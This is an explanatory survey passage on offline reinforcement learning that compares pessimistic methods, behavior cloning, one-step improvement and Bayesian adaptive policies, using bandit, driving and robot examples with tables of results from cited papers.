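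The 80–20 bandit shows the change from imitation to improvement. Its demonstrator pulls the worse arm, worth 0.25, 80% of the time and the better arm, worth 0.50, 20% of the time, for an average of 0.30 per pull. If f can take any values between 0 and 1 and the recorded averages are exact, we can solve for the critic and then for the policy. Under relative pessimism, the resulting policy chooses the better arm with probability 0.2 + 0.04β, which rises from the demonstrator's 0.2 at β = 0 until it reaches 1 at β = 20.

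| β | Better arm, relative | Reward | Better arm, absolute | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | anything | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.10 or 0.80 (tied) | 0.275 or 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Under absolute pessimism with β = 0, the critic can value everything at zero, so all policies tie, including the one that always pulls the worse arm. At β = 1, one of the two best-scoring policies still earns less than the demonstrator. From β = 2 upward, both forms of pessimism choose the same policy in this example. Absolute pessimism ensures a policy at least as good as the demonstrator's only when β is large enough for the data to constrain the critic. With a finite dataset, however, a very large β makes either method fit noise.

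Cheng and colleagues similarly found that, on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, ATAC outperformed the behavior policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. A designer could therefore start with β near 0 and raise it gradually in use.

ATAC did worse than the demonstrators on Cheng and colleagues' datasets of human demonstrations. On one manipulation task, the people scored 207.8, ATAC's final policy 53.1 and behavior cloning 34.4. On another, the people scored 86.1 and ATAC 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the candidate policies did not include the behavior policy. If the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy, step 4 can't use it for comparison. This failure is most likely with human demonstrators, whose habits are hard to express as a function of the current state.

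Relative pessimism has since appeared in the training of language models on answers that another policy produced. Such training typically makes a recorded answer more likely if its reward is above a reference level and less likely if it is below. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) analyzes the effect of lowering that level by a constant δ. Every recorded answer gets the same extra upward push, which is equivalent to adding δ times the behavior cloning objective. The paper shows that when the training also penalizes distance from a reference model, it solves, under further conditions, a game of the same form as ATAC's. The paper also bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of any other policy, and the bound includes a term for how poorly the data cover that other policy. This term is zero for the behavior policy, so the trained policy is guaranteed to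 do at least as well as the behavior policy, up to an error of order 1/√n for n prompts.

### One step of improvement over the demonstrator

Some offline methods make their reliance on π_b explicit by improving on it only once. These *one-step* methods estimate Q^b, the values of actions when π_b chooses all later actions, then choose a policy that favors actions with high Q^b but stays close to π_b. *Critic regularization*, used in the popular 2020 method Conservative Q-learning (CQL), instead improves the policy many times. In each round, it lowers the values of actions the new policy favors and raises those of recorded actions.

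Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two can yield the same policy. Let y(s, a) be the target for the critic, meaning the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state under π. With a regularization coefficient of 1, the critic that minimizes their loss is

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) π_b(a|s) / π(a|s)

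The next round's target averages Q over the actions of π. This multiplies by π(a|s), which cancels the denominator and leaves an average of y over the actions of π_b. The targets therefore converge to Q^b, whatever π is. The many-step method never evaluates its own policy's future decisions, only the demonstrator's. Its policy maximizes the average of log Q^b + log π_b − log π, which is also the one-step objective, and the solution is

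π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) Q^b(s, a)

In the 80–20 bandit, the weights are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the learner picks the better arm a third of the time, compared with a fifth for the demonstrator. It earns 0.33 per pull instead of 0.30. If the values are exact, weighting π_b by Q^b never lowers the average of Q^b in any state, and by the policy improvement theorem a policy that does this in every state is at least as good as π_b.

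How far this policy moves from the demonstrator's depends on the zero point of the reward scale. The proof requires positive rewards, and Eysenbach and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the constant does change the regularized policy. In the bandit, adding 1 to both rewards makes the weights 1.0 and 0.3 and lowers the better arm's probability from 0.33 to 0.23.

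The equivalence also assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact targets, a converged critic and a policy that stays within the support of π_b. The critic's loss is a form of cross-entropy, whereas CQL and most other practical methods use squared error. In small grid problems that met the assumptions, the action probabilities of the two methods agreed with an R² of at least 0.999.

Eysenbach and colleagues then tested CQL itself, which violates the assumptions. They built a grid with three cells where one-step improvement leads away from a high reward, and strongly regularized CQL made the same mistake. In most of 100 randomized versions of the grid, when CQL departed from the optimal action, it agreed with the one-step policy far more often than the 20 percent expected by chance. The match was closest at a moderate regularization coefficient of 10. A very large coefficient pushed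 CQL past the one-step policy toward the random behavior policy.

The resemblance was weaker on four standard robot-control datasets. CQL's actions moved closer to the recorded ones during training, though on one dataset they later began to drift away. Regularizing the policy directly reduced the squared distance to about a third of CQL's. CQL also overestimated its returns on two of the four datasets, although in theory it should underestimate them. The experiments support the idea that CQL implicitly pulls its policy toward the demonstrator's, but the exact equivalence holds only for the idealized version.

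One exact step is enough for the floor, but in general it does not reach the best policy the data support. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) studies a method that keeps the first policy near the recorded actions and each later policy near its predecessor. It proves that two such steps can reach results that no single step of any size can. Its example minimizes ½(x₁² + 2x₂²) from the point (1, 1). Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9), while a single step that brings x₁ to 1/4 has size 3 and leaves x₂ at 1/7.

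Another experiment compared a chain of four policies with TD3+BC, which trains a single policy to maximize estimated value while penalizing squared distance from the recorded actions. The experiment covered nine simulated robot tasks, scored so that 100 is roughly expert level. A larger total step size weakens the pull toward the data.

| Total step size | TD3+BC | Four policies |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
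| above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

Extra steps help most when the constraint toward the data is weak and make little difference when it is strong, so a designer with four policies has more room for error in choosing its strength. The improvement may not come from keeping each policy near its predecessor. When Choi and colleagues tied the later policies to the first one instead, scores rose on some tasks and fell on others, and the average hardly changed. Part of the improvement could come from the first policy, which takes a smaller step and also supplies the actions for estimating values.

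Taking more steps can also lower scores. With a different rule for extracting the policy and a total step size of 1.5, one step kept high scores on two expert datasets, while scores collapsed with longer chains. So the recent evidence gives no general reason to take more than one step on narrow expert data. A second step is more attractive when the demonstrator leaves room for improvement and the value estimates are good enough to guide it.

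### The demonstrator as a prior

A statistical bound can also pull a learned policy toward the demonstrator's. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, study decisions without later consequences, such as a streaming service's recommendations, where the system logs each action's probability. They call the behavior policy the logging policy. The *risk* of a policy π is 1 minus its expected reward. The risk estimate R̂ weights each logged reward by π(a|x)/max(p, τ), where p is the logged probability and τ keeps the weights from becoming huge.

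London and Sandler treat a policy as a probability distribution over fixed decision rules. Before seeing the data, the designer picks a prior distribution P; training then produces a distribution Q. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ R̂ + √( 2(R̂ − 1 + 1/τ) K / (τ(n − 1)) ) + 2K / (τ(n − 1)), where K = KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. If P is a normal distribution centered on the logging policy's parameters, this distance includes the squared difference between the new parameters and the logging policy's. Minimizing the bound therefore means improving the estimated reward with a penalty for each departure from the logging policy.

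A given KL distance raises the bound less as the number of records, n, grows. With R̂ = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, moving to a KL distance of 20 raises the bound by about 0.34 when n is 10,000 and by about 0.03 when n is a million.

The theorem holds for any prior the designer fixes before seeing the data, so deference to the demonstrator comes from the designer's choice of prior. A prior centered on uniformly random choice is equally valid and gives the ordinary penalty on large parameters. London and Sandler recommend centering the prior on the logging policy when that policy performs better than random choice, which the designer can check in the logs. In their experiments, the logging-policy penalty beat the ordinary one whenever that condition held.

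### Which kind of deference each method shows

| Method | Copies the demonstrator when unsure | Performance floor |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Yes, for each poorly recorded action | Yes, with slack |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Only in refusing to raise an action's probability | Not proved |
| ATAC | Fully at β = 0, less as β grows | Yes, if the demonstrator's policy is a candidate |
| One step, coefficient 1 | Stays close even when sure | Yes, if the values are exact |
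| Logging-policy penalty | Stays close, less so with more records | Only up to the slack in the bound |

SPIBB best fits what people ordinarily mean by deferring when unsure, because it stops restricting an action once the dataset has enough records of it. By contrast, the one-step policy in the 80–20 bandit chooses the better arm only a third of the time, even with unlimited data. ATAC with a fixed β has the same limitation, so in its theoretical analysis β increases with the size of the dataset.

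Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, distinguish penalties for uncertainty from penalties for distance from the recorded policy. They describe the distance penalty as imitation that permits minor deviations, and note that it may miss the optimal policy even with infinite data. Their version weights the penalty by a number α between 0 and 1, and becomes identical to imitation once α reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that threshold is 0.01. At or above the threshold, the learner defers to the demonstrator however strong the evidence against doing so.

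None of these methods asks a mentor to make the decision. Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as "asking for help from the baseline" when it is uncertain, but the help is a stored probability. In the example, the policy gives C to one patient in ten by a random draw, whereas a doctor at the bedside might see why a particular patient should not get it.

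## The view that pessimism follows the data and not the demonstrator

The penalty in a basic pessimistic method depends on how many records an action has, not on who produced them. If a skilled clinician and a careless one left records with the same counts and outcomes, the LCB rule would learn the same policy from both. A skeptic can therefore say that pessimism resembles deference on expert data only because experts repeat themselves, so their usual actions have the most records. This objection applies to the penalty itself, but not to SPIBB and similar methods, which are designed to fall back on the demonstrator's policy.

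### A guarantee against every covered policy

Putting any policy π in place of the best policy in the definition of C* gives a coverage coefficient C_π for that policy. Jiang and Xie prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a pessimistic learner's policy π̂ satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × (V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( C_π log(|F||Π|/δ) / N )

for any policy π in the set Π of candidates. F is the set of value functions the learner can represent. It must contain the true value function of every candidate and meet a stricter condition for π. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which π someone will compare it with.

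The behavior policy is one possible π. If the data come from running it, its coefficient is 1, the lowest possible, so the guarantee is tightest for the demonstrator. But the advantage is modest, since a policy with a coefficient of 4 gets a bound only twice as wide, and both bounds shrink with more data. With enough data, the learner must come close to the better policy, even if that policy differs from the demonstrator's.

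Nobody needs to have followed π from start to finish. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the demonstrator chooses at random. Over 20 steps, the demonstrator picks the first action every time in about one of a million runs, and a method that reweights whole recorded trajectories would need one of those runs. Yet the policy "always pick the first action" has a coefficient of only 2, because half of all records show that action. Records of single steps are enough as long as what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

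### Joining two poor trajectories

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines *stitching* as combining segments of different trajectories into one that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose two drivers each make 100 trips from a depot to a hospital through the same junction. A fast stretch of road earns 1 and a slow one earns 0. One driver takes the fast road to the junction and the slow road after it. The other does the reverse, so every recorded trip earns 1.

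| Method | Depot to junction | Junction to hospital | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | either road, 50–50 | either road, 50–50 | 1 |
| One step of greedy improvement | either road, 50–50 | fast | 1.5 |
| Value iteration with LCB | fast | fast | 2 |

Value iteration works backward, so it scores the roads out of the junction first. With L = 1.36, an estimate from 100 records carries a penalty of about 0.14, so the fast road scores 0.86 and the slow one −0.14. The junction is worth the higher score, 0.86, so the roads out of the depot score 1.73 and 0.73. The learner takes the fast road both times, a route that neither driver drove. A one-step method values each road out of the depot by what its driver did afterward. Both roads led to a total of 1, so the method scores them equally.

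Each of the four stretches makes up a quarter of the records, and the joined route spends half its time on each of its two stretches, so its coefficient is 2. Each driver's own route also has a coefficient of 2, so the guarantee is just as strong for the joined route, which nobody drove, as for the routes the drivers took.

Pessimism still limits which segments the learner will join. If the second driver had made only one trip, the fast road out of the junction would score −0.36, and the learner would keep to the slow road. With two trips, the fast road would score 0.04, and the learner would take it. The first driver's preference for the slow road affects the learner's choice only through the number of records it produced.

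Pessimism adds a test of whether each segment has enough records to rely on, but it isn't what joins the segments. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) finds that updating each state's value from the next state's estimate usually helps with this joining, or stitching, but isn't sufficient for it. Agents that learned from complete returns also managed some stitching in a simulated task of moving objects, and larger value networks helped both kinds of agent.

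Stitching also requires that states recorded as the same actually be the same. If the fast road out of the junction passes under a low bridge and only the second driver's van fits, a learner whose data omits vehicle height will join the first driver's route in to the second driver's route out, even though the first driver's vehicle can't get under the bridge. Two patients with the same recorded measurements can likewise differ in an unrecorded way that affects which treatment works.

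### When cloning stops improving

Kumar and colleagues compare cloning with a conservative form of value iteration. They assume that the total discounted reward of any trajectory is at most 1, which suits tasks that pay once for success. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective length of the task and S the number of states. Without constants and logarithms, their bounds on suboptimality are

cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

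conservative learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

The term (C* − 1)H/2 doesn't contain N. It limits how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and a perfect copy falls short by the same amount. More records make the copy more accurate without making the demonstrator any better. Every term in the conservative bound shrinks as N grows. With 50 states and H = 20, the bounds are:

| Records | Cloning, C* = 1 | Conservative, C* = 1 | Cloning, C* = 1.05 | Conservative, C* = 1.05 |
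|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.50 | 0.033 |

A small departure from purely expert data reverses the comparison. But the comparison is between upper bounds, and the one for cloning can be much too high. Suppose a demonstrator always acts optimally but starts from different states than the learner will. C* is then above 1, even though a perfect copy of the demonstrator would also act optimally. Cloning stops improving short of optimal performance only if the demonstrator makes mistakes that reduce its reward.

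The skeptic has to concede that cloning is near-optimal in the worst case when C* = 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline learner loses at least an amount of order SH/N in some environment, and cloning achieves that rate up to logarithmic factors. The loss comes from states missing from the dataset, as in Rashidinejad and colleagues' limit for purely expert data.

A method can do better in particular environments than its worst-case bound. Kumar and colleagues point to sparse rewards and to tasks with few *critical states*. With sparse rewards, the total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task, which both bounds above already assume. Sparse rewards alone don't favor the conservative method, since cloning still has the lower of the two bounds at C* = 1.

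A critical state is one where only a few actions will work, such as a narrow doorway or the moment a robot closes its gripper. In the middle of a wide room, many directions are nearly as good as the best one, and a learner can soon identify the bad ones from the rewards. Cloning tries to match the expert's exact choices even there. Kumar and colleagues prove that if every policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step in a task of H steps, a method restricted to well-recorded actions does at least as well as cloning, up to constants. However, the proof also requires a minimum number of records for every action in every state, which an expert who always acts the same way would never supply.

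### Why noisy data can beat expert data

Kumar and colleagues also ask whether a conservative learner with noisy data can beat cloning with the same amount of expert data. Their condition is that any state-action pair that takes up at least b/H of the best policy's time must make up at least b of the data. Each such pair then has at least m = bN expected records, and the error is at most of order

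√(H/m) + H/m + √(m/N) + C*S/N

They set m near √H and obtain an error that grows like √H, compared with H for cloning. That setting proves little, because total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no policy can lose more than 1. The bound becomes informative once m is well above H. With H = 100, m = 10,000, ten million records, 100,000 states and C* = 2, the conservative bound is about 0.16, while the bound for cloning an expert with as many records is 1. The advantage appears in long tasks with many rarely visited states, provided the data cover the important states heavily.

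Noisy data helps because an expert who never makes mistakes leaves no record of what happens after one. A policy that copies this expert will eventually reach an unfamiliar state. Failed attempts near the expert's path give a reward-based learner evidence about which actions to avoid there, whereas a cloner trained on the same failures would imitate them.

### Gridworlds, robots and Atari

Kumar and colleagues first tested these predictions in ten-by-ten grids with a reward of 1 at the goal, lava that ended any chance of reward, and a 10 percent chance of moving in the wrong direction. Each route had one critical state, three, or only critical states. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy under the same starting conditions. When that policy started from other places, the conservative and policy-constraint methods did much better than cloning. Their advantage grew as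 the researchers mixed in data from a random policy.

The robot experiments used CQL as the conservative method. In three simulated drawer tasks, the expert data consisted of 5,000 successful attempts by a scripted program, and the noisy data consisted of 5,000 attempts by a version of the program that often failed. Other data came from a scripted four-legged robot in a maze and from people controlling a simulated hand. The table gives success rates in percent.

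| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, untuned, expert data | CQL, tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an obstacle first | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
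| Hammer, human data | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Door, human data | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Pen, human data | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |

The drawer results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pessimism defers to the demonstrator. CQL learned a far better policy from a demonstrator that often failed than from one that succeeded in every recorded attempt. On the data with no failures, it also performed well below the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's performance was not a floor in practice.

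Tuned CQL beat cloning on expert data in five of seven Atari games. It also beat the cloned expert in five games when half of CQL's data came from early, mostly random play. In Asterix, CQL scored 157.5 on the mixed data, against 41.1 for the cloned expert. CQL also beat a one-step method on the same mixed data in five games, which fits the idea that long games offer many chances to stitch together good parts of different trajectories.

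These results depend on tuning. Untuned CQL scored below cloning on nine of the eleven maze, drawer and hand datasets. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL by tracking how its value estimates changed during training, without running the policy, and compared it with cloning's best checkpoint. Even so, a designer who runs a conservative method with standard settings on expert data may well get a worse policy than cloning would produce.

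### Where cloning still wins

Several earlier studies that Kumar and colleagues cite had found cloning better than offline reinforcement learning on human demonstrations and some other tasks. In some of them, the best method was *filtered cloning*, which copies only the trajectories with the highest total reward. Filtering uses rewards without estimating the value of individual actions. It can remove a bad demonstrator's trajectories from a mixture, but it couldn't help with the two drivers because their trips all earned the same total reward. It also discards records, so it has a worse guarantee than ordinary cloning on purely expert data.

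More recent comparisons don't show a general winner either. Part of the older gap came from weak cloning baselines. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning performs about as well as many established offline methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, when the policy can represent several ways of acting in the same state. An ordinary cloned policy may average two good actions into a bad one.

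Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained single policies to control 16 simulated walking robots. They compared cloning with implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions. On expert data, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other, at about 63 for walking forward and 67 for walking backward. On data recorded throughout the demonstrators' training, implicit Q-learning scored 4.9 points higher going forward and 9.0 higher going backward. When 70 percent of the data came from the early, poor phase of training, it scored 6.1 points higher going forward but 2.7 lower going backward. Poor data therefore doesn't guarantee that offline reinforcement learning will outperform cloning.

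The case for improving on a demonstrator is stronger when the demonstrator is a program whose behavior engineers can vary. Jauhri, Prasad and Chalvatzaki (2026), in *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers*, randomized the settings of a simple robot controller and trained an offline learner on the resulting data. The learned policies succeeded in 98 percent of simulated attempts to open and pass through a door, 80 percent with a drawer, and 78 percent at opening a cupboard while placing an object inside. They outperformed both the controller and cloning. On a real robot, with no further training, they succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with the drawer and 68 percent with the cupboard.

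Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, note that large-scale robot control still relies mainly on cloning. They hypothesize that human demonstrations follow very narrow paths and that people's actions depend on more than the current state. They built scripted demonstrators with these properties and trained cloned policies on a practically unlimited supply of their data. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed, while policies that chose 25 at a time did much better. These experiments concern cloning only, but narrow paths would also leave an offline learner few alternatives to compare and few places where paths cross and can be stitched together. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) adds that cloning is popular partly because successful demonstrations are comparatively easy to collect in robotics, whereas offline reinforcement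 learning is better suited to large datasets of mixed quality.

The best amount of imitation also changes with the data. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, ran TD3+BC with 12 strengths of its copying term, which pulls the policy toward the recorded actions. Weakening the term raised scores on lower-quality datasets but left them unchanged or lowered them on high-quality ones. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains part of this pattern. When the recorded actions are poor, the copying term prevents the policy from fully adopting better actions with higher estimated values.

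### Coverage as the demonstrator's choice

A defender of the deference reading can accept all these results and still object that the demonstrator determines the coverage by choosing which actions to take and, through them, which states to reach. The guarantee is empty for any policy that needs an action the demonstrator always avoids. The learner could join the two drivers' routes only because each driver had chosen one of the fast roads. If both had avoided the fast road out of the junction, perhaps because it floods, a sufficiently pessimistic learner would have avoided it too, even though the data contained no record of a flood.

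On this reply, the demonstrator determines which options the learner can seriously consider, and the rewards determine which one it chooses. This deference is limited, but it could be valuable. Experienced doctors avoid some harmful treatments so consistently that the records contain no examples of the harm. A learner that stays with recorded treatments benefits from the doctors' judgment without needing their reasons.

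The reply is most convincing when the demonstrator alone determined what was in the dataset. Jiang and Xie describe offline data logged from a system's normal operations, where the demonstrator's habits largely determine what the learner can do. But in their drawer experiments, Kumar and colleagues added the noise that made the large improvement possible. They recommend doing the same in practice, for example by running a cloned policy and adding its failures to the expert's records. The expert's policy stays the same, but the pessimistic learner gains evidence about actions the expert never took.

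## The view that pessimism is a bet on good data

Avoiding whatever doctors avoid is sensible only if they had good reasons. A treatment can also be missing from the records because the hospital didn't stock it or nobody there had learned to use it. The data look the same in each case, so a pessimistic learner avoids the treatment whatever the reason. On this view, pessimism is one of several ways to handle missing evidence, and it works well only when the demonstrator tried good actions.

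### Optimism and pessimism have the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study bandits in which each arm has a fixed number of records, with at least one for every arm. They consider every rule that ranks arms by

score(a) = r̂(a) + α / √N(a)

A negative α gives the LCB rule, and α = 0 gives the neutral rule, which picks the highest average. A positive α gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to arms with few records. UCB is a standard method for online learning, where trying an uncertain arm provides information. An offline learner that makes one final choice cannot use that information, so optimism looks like a mistake.

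By the usual worst-case standard, pessimism isn't a bet on good data. Let n_min be the number of records for the least-tried arm. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule in the family, from ordinary LCB through neutral to ordinary UCB, loses at most an amount of order 1/√n_min, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on that order. The least-tried arm might be slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and n_min records are too few to tell which, so whether a rule favors that arm or avoids it, it will be wrong on some bandit.

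The rules differ a great deal on individual bandits. Suppose one arm has 90 records and another has 10, their means differ by 1, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1 around their means. At α = −1.58 the penalties are 0.17 and 0.50, so the pessimistic rule gives the arm with 90 records an advantage of 1/3. At α = 1.58 the optimistic rule gives the other arm the same advantage. The table shows how often each rule picks the worse arm.

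| Rule | Well-tried arm is better | Rarely tried arm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Neutral | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Optimistic | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Pessimism has a lower expected loss than neutrality here only if the well-tried arm is better with probability above 94 percent. If the means differ by 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 57 percent. At even odds, neutrality always has the lower expected loss. A designer who chooses pessimism in this bandit is betting that the demonstrator favored the better arm.

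Xiao and colleagues use mirrored pairs of bandits like these to prove that no rule is best on every bandit. They divide a rule's loss on a bandit by the lowest loss achieved on that bandit by any rule whose worst-case loss is near-optimal. For every rule, the largest ratio grows without limit as records accumulate.

### What the demonstrator must have tried

With many arms, the conditions for success stop being symmetrical. Write Δ_i for the gap between the best arm's mean and arm i's mean, n_i for the number of records of arm i, and k for the number of arms. Xiao and colleagues prove these bounds:

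LCB loss ≤ min over i of [ Δ_i + √(8 log(k/δ) / n_i) ] + δ

UCB loss ≤ min over i of [ Δ_i + max over arms j worse than i of √(8 log(k/δ) / n_j) ] + δ

The LCB bound is small if one good arm has many records. The UCB bound is small only if there is a good arm and every arm worse than it has many records, because a bad arm with few records gets a large bonus. The good arm itself needs only one record. So if the demonstrator almost always chose bad arms, UCB can still find a good one by elimination, while LCB picks a bad one.

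Simulations with 100 arms, whose means were spread evenly between 0 and 1, agreed with the bounds. LCB did best when 30 percent of the records came from the best arm and the rest were spread evenly, and also when the favored arm was the tenth best. UCB did best when the best arm supplied one record in 10,000, and also when the ten best arms were all rare in the data.

The bet is easier to win than the two-armed table suggests. Suppose a random subset of the arms has a great many records each, and every other arm has one. LCB's bound is then the gap of the best heavily recorded arm, while UCB's is the gap of the worst arm with a single record. With ten arms, five of them heavily recorded, LCB has the better bound in 251 of the 252 possible cases. The exception is when the heavily recorded arms are the five worst. These are comparisons of upper bounds, but in Xiao and colleagues' simulations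 LCB also outperformed the other two rules on a share of bandits that approached 100 percent as the number of arms grew. With two arms, LCB and UCB each performed best half the time.

So pessimism needs a demonstrator who tried at least one good option repeatedly, not necessarily an expert. When there are many options, even an aimless demonstrator will often do that. Buckman and colleagues argue that untried options are poor bets in practice, because in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and no dataset is large enough to evaluate most of them. A learner without pessimism will overestimate some of those policies and pick one, which will probably be bad. This argument is plausible for policies that differ from the demonstrator's in many small, arbitrary ways, but weaker for a specific alternative that people elsewhere use successfully.

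### Why theorems that fix C* favor pessimism

These results differ from Rashidinejad and colleagues' theorems, in which the best-average rule does much worse than LCB, because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues allow only bandits in which the best arm supplies at least a fraction 1/C* of the data, while Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and let any arm be best. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) make the same point in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* and conclude that the findings don't contradict each other.

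If a dataset has 990 records of one arm and 10 of another, and either arm may be best, the worst case is that the rare arm is best. Every rule's guarantee is then of order 1/√10, or about 0.32. Requiring C* to be about 1.01 rules out that case, so the best arm has 990 records and LCB's guarantee tightens to order 1/√990, or about 0.03. Assuming a small C* therefore means assuming that the demonstrator favored the best arm, and the theorem gives the tighter guarantee if that assumption is true.

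Xiao and colleagues also looked for a standard that would favor pessimism without fixing C*. They divide a rule's loss on each bandit by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's mean if one knew which arm was best. Under this *weighted criterion*, LCB's ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The ratios for UCB and the neutral rule outgrow any such bound on some sequences of datasets.

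The weighting explains the result. When the best arm has 10,000 records, its mean can be estimated to within about 0.01, so a loss of 0.3 counts as a serious failure. When it has one record, the estimate is off by about 1, and the same loss hardly counts. The criterion therefore gives little weight to cases where the demonstrator neglected the best arm, which is where LCB does badly. Xiao and colleagues present it as a characterization of pessimism, which they say helps when the data are informative about the best option's value.

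Pessimism needs no such assumption when the comparison is with the demonstrator. LCB picks the highest score, which is at least the average of all the scores weighted by how often the demonstrator chose each arm. That average equals the demonstrator's recorded reward minus an average penalty of

L × Σ √n_i / n

where n is the total number of records. For counts of 990 and 10 this is about 0.035L, while the penalty on the rare arm alone is 0.32L. A rarely tried arm has a large penalty but little weight in the average. Sentenac and colleagues show that LCB's worst shortfall against the demonstrator is at most of this smaller order, while UCB's is of order 1/√n_min. LCB keeps close to the performance floor even when the demonstrator's choices were poor. Only the hope of coming close to the best arm is a bet on what the demonstrator tried.

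### Averaging over the possible environments

A pessimistic learner prepares for a bad version of whatever it doesn't know. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior, a probability for each possible environment, and updates it on the dataset. The result is a posterior, P(M | D), which gives the probability of environment M given data D. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, propose choosing the policy with the highest average return under it:

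J_Bayes(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy by this measure generally has to change its behavior in response to what it observes. The agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in. Each observation after deployment makes some candidate environments more probable and others less, and a policy that ignores its history can't use that information. They also show that even the best fixed policy can do far worse than the best adaptive one.

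Their example is a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips along a shorter side street. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, while an adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if traffic is heavy. In another example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and must use an image to identify the right one. If a fixed policy picks a locked door from the image, it tries that door forever.

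Ghosh and colleagues built an approximate version with several value functions. The agent gives less weight to those whose predictions fail during the episode. Trained on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79 percent of new ones, against 75 percent for a conservative agent. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. Gains on the standard robot-control datasets were minor. The researchers attribute this to the data, which rarely left several clearly different possibilities open. They also expect no gain in the driving example if the data contain no trips on side streets.

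Some Bayesian objections to LCB apply even when the learner can't adapt later. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) considers a learner that simply chooses an action, in bandits where each arm's mean is a linear function of known features. It argues that LCB is the wrong method when the aim is a low average loss under the posterior. Its alternative directly minimizes an upper bound on that loss and has tighter guarantees than LCB.

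### An arm the demonstrator never tried

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder case in which an action is missing from the data. In its bandit example, the dataset contains only one of the two arms. That arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The other arm also gives 1 or 0, but with an unknown probability. After training, the agent plays 100 rounds and sees each reward.

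They trained an ensemble of models on the data. The models' predictions differed little for the recorded arm and about ten times as much for the unrecorded one. A large enough penalty on this disagreement makes the agent choose the recorded arm in all 100 rounds, so it earns about 50 whatever the other arm is worth. Without the penalty, the agent learned to try the unrecorded arm briefly and then commit to whichever arm looked better. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unrecorded arm was worse, and much more when that arm was better.

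A simple policy of this kind shows how large the difference is. It pulls the unrecorded arm ten times, keeps pulling it if at least six pulls gave a reward, and otherwise returns to the recorded arm.

| True mean of the unrecorded arm | Penalized agent | Ten trials, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 46.0 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 56.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 89.9 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 50 | 60.2 |

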